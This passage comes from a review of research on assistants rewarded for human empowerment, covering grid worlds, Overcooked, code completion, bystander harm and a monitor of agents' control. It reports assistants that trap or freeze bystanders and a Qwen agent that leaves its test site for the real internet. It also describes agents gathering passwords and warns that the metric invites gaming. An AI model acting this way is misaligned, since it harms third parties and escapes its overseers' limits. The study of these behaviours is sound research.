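where $s_+$ is a state that follows after a random delay. Suppose the left room is 50% likely before the person acts and 90% likely once they turn left. If they do end up there, the reward is $\log_2 1.8 \approx 0.85$ bits.

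Two contrastive networks score how well a later state fits the present one, but only one also takes the person's action as input. The difference between their scores estimates the logarithm above.

In Du and colleagues' grid world with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly but did about as well in the end. With more blocks, up to ten, it earned much more reward, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in *Overcooked*, a cooking game for two, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. The average rewards were:

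| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the more informative comparison because it did better than Du and colleagues' method in every kitchen. The gains over the random assistant were between 21% and 40%. In one kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. This gave the partner's action more influence, even if filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner. No real people took part.

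Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a sufficiently long horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. More empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Like Ji and colleagues' result, this is a lower bound and does not show which of the assistant's options is best.

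Effective empowerment also has a weakness when people know what they want. It is zero in any state where a person always makes the same choice, however well the assistant serves them. The assistant can therefore increase its reward by leading people to states where their next move is hard to predict.

### Assistants that write code

That tendency may be useful to programmers, who often want an assistant to fill in the obvious parts and stop when a real decision comes up. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train language models to do this from existing programs, without human feedback.

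They cut each program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a threshold. At $\eta = 0.32$, the probability must stay above 0.80. If each token (a word or part of one) has a probability of 0.95, the continuation stops after four tokens, since $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ and $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. At $\eta = 4$, it stops after 54 tokens.

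The method is only loosely related to empowerment. Predictable text carries little information about the programmer's choices, so the programmer loses little control by letting the assistant write it. But the method never estimates what the programmer can do afterwards, and it can end a suggestion at an unusual variable name just as it can at a design decision.

In simulations on 554 programming problems, another language model, Gemma 3 27B, played the programmer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant, this training produced a success rate more than twice that of the best alternative. The alternatives included assistants trained to write short continuations of fixed or random length, so brevity alone does not explain the gain.

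Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens:

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 14 people | 4 people |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The reported $p$-value of 0.015 for the preference matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives 0.03, which is still reasonable evidence. Only 11 of the 18 participants found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Unlike the simulations, the user study had no other assistant trained to be brief, so people may have liked having fewer and shorter interruptions. All the problems came from competitive programming, where code differs a good deal from ordinary software.

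### When helping one person reduces another's control

Each of these assistants had one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) added a bystander. In its 5-by-5 grids, a user and a bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and an assistant moves boxes that can block either of them. The assistant's reward depends only on the user.

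A person's empowerment is measured by how much their first action reveals about their position three steps later, summed over the episode. The calculation assumes that everyone moves at random after the first action, so it reflects the layout the assistant has created but not what the assistant would do next. The bystander counts as disempowered if their total is lower than it is with an assistant that acts at random.

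Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control:

| Assistant's abilities | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
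| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harm to the bystander was common under both rewards, but less so under the empowerment reward. The difference was significant for the two assistants that can move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant freezes the bystander to stop them interfering with the user. The empowerment reward is calculated as if the bystander moves at random, so an assistant trained on it has much less reason to freeze them.

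In the layouts with the greatest losses, the assistant often did what A does in the doorway example. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. This last case counts as disempowerment because the comparison is with an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. A comparison with no assistant could give a lower rate of disempowerment. The layouts also make conflict somewhat more likely, because the generator searches for places where boxes can trap the user.

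Yang and colleagues prove that the bystander loses control overall if two conditions hold. First, the assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander, such as blocking a doorway, more often than the random assistant does. Second, the resulting harm outweighs any gains to the bystander from the assistant's other behaviour. The theorem is little more than a sum of gains and losses, so the evidence that this happens often comes from the experiments.

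#### Rewarding both people's control

The proposed remedy is to reward the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested it in 110 further layouts. The original reward disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's task reward fell significantly.

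A sum of bits tends to favour an even split. Splitting ten options evenly between two people gives a total of 4.64 bits, while giving nine to one person and one to the other gives 3.17. The harm to the user may also depend on the equal weights in this experiment. In the doorway example, a weight of 0.22 on B was enough to clear the way. Yang and colleagues say that choosing the weights is difficult because nothing determines who should have priority. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

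### Measuring the control of language-model agents

Researchers can also use empowerment estimates to monitor how much control an AI agent itself has. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduce EELMA, a method for agents that read and write text. It turns each observation and action into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then uses the same difference between two scores that Myers and colleagues use to estimate how much knowing the agent's next action helps predict a later state. The calculation does not use the agent's goals or rewards.

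In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. When a language model reworded the observations, the average estimate stayed close to the true average in the grid world (0.155 against 0.134 bits) but fell to 0.025 bits in the puzzle, where the true average was 0.295 bits.

Song and colleagues also compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more task reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39, which could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.14$). Simpler measures, such as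 the variety of pages visited, were less correlated with reward.

The exceptions show how the measure can mislead. On the Reddit tasks, a Qwen model scored high on empowerment but did badly, because it left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its attempts. In a set of customer-service tasks where every model nearly always failed, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They invented invalid commands, and the measure counted the varied error messages as outcomes they controlled.

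A further experiment tested whether the measure could show when an agent gains important access. Agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a site's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate averaged 0.15 bits when the agent typed a valid password and −0.11 bits when it typed an invalid one. The true quantity cannot be negative, so these figures are better for comparing actions than as measurements in bits. An overseer could use a jump in the estimate to notice that an agent had gained access to something important, without listing every kind of access in advance.

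Using the same measure as a training reward would encourage the agent to collect passwords whether or not its task required them, to leave the test site, and to produce varied errors. The correlations with task performance come from agents that had no incentive to raise their score, and could disappear once agents were trained to raise it. Song and colleagues consider training on the measure promising, but warn that it can encourage metric gaming and unsafe exploration. They recommend using it alongside task success and separate safety checks.

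### Whose control, and which options

The best argument for rewarding an assistant for a person's control is that the assistant does not need to know the person's goal. It can keep many goals within reach instead of guessing one, since a wrong guess may lead it to put a block on the right goal. The reward also gives the assistant no direct reason to seek power for itself, although it might still do so on the person's behalf.

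Someone must decide whose control an assistant should increase. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the empowerment reward would produce an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment, which somebody could use against political opponents. Even with the right sign, an assistant that empowers only its owner can leave everyone else worse off, as happened to the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' study.

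The horizon matters as much for people as for robots. A seat belt limits what a passenger can do in the next few seconds but may preserve decades of choices, so an assistant with a three-step horizon would have a reason to unfasten it. With a very long horizon, small obstacles barely reduce measured empowerment, because the person can eventually get round them.

People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that maximised the couple's empowerment might discourage them from starting a family. Counting options also ignores their quality. Song and colleagues note that one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones.

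Du and colleagues suggest an assistant that pursues a goal when it can infer one with confidence and otherwise preserves the person's options. In the lander game, such a copilot would keep the craft steady while the player's target was unclear, then help the player land.
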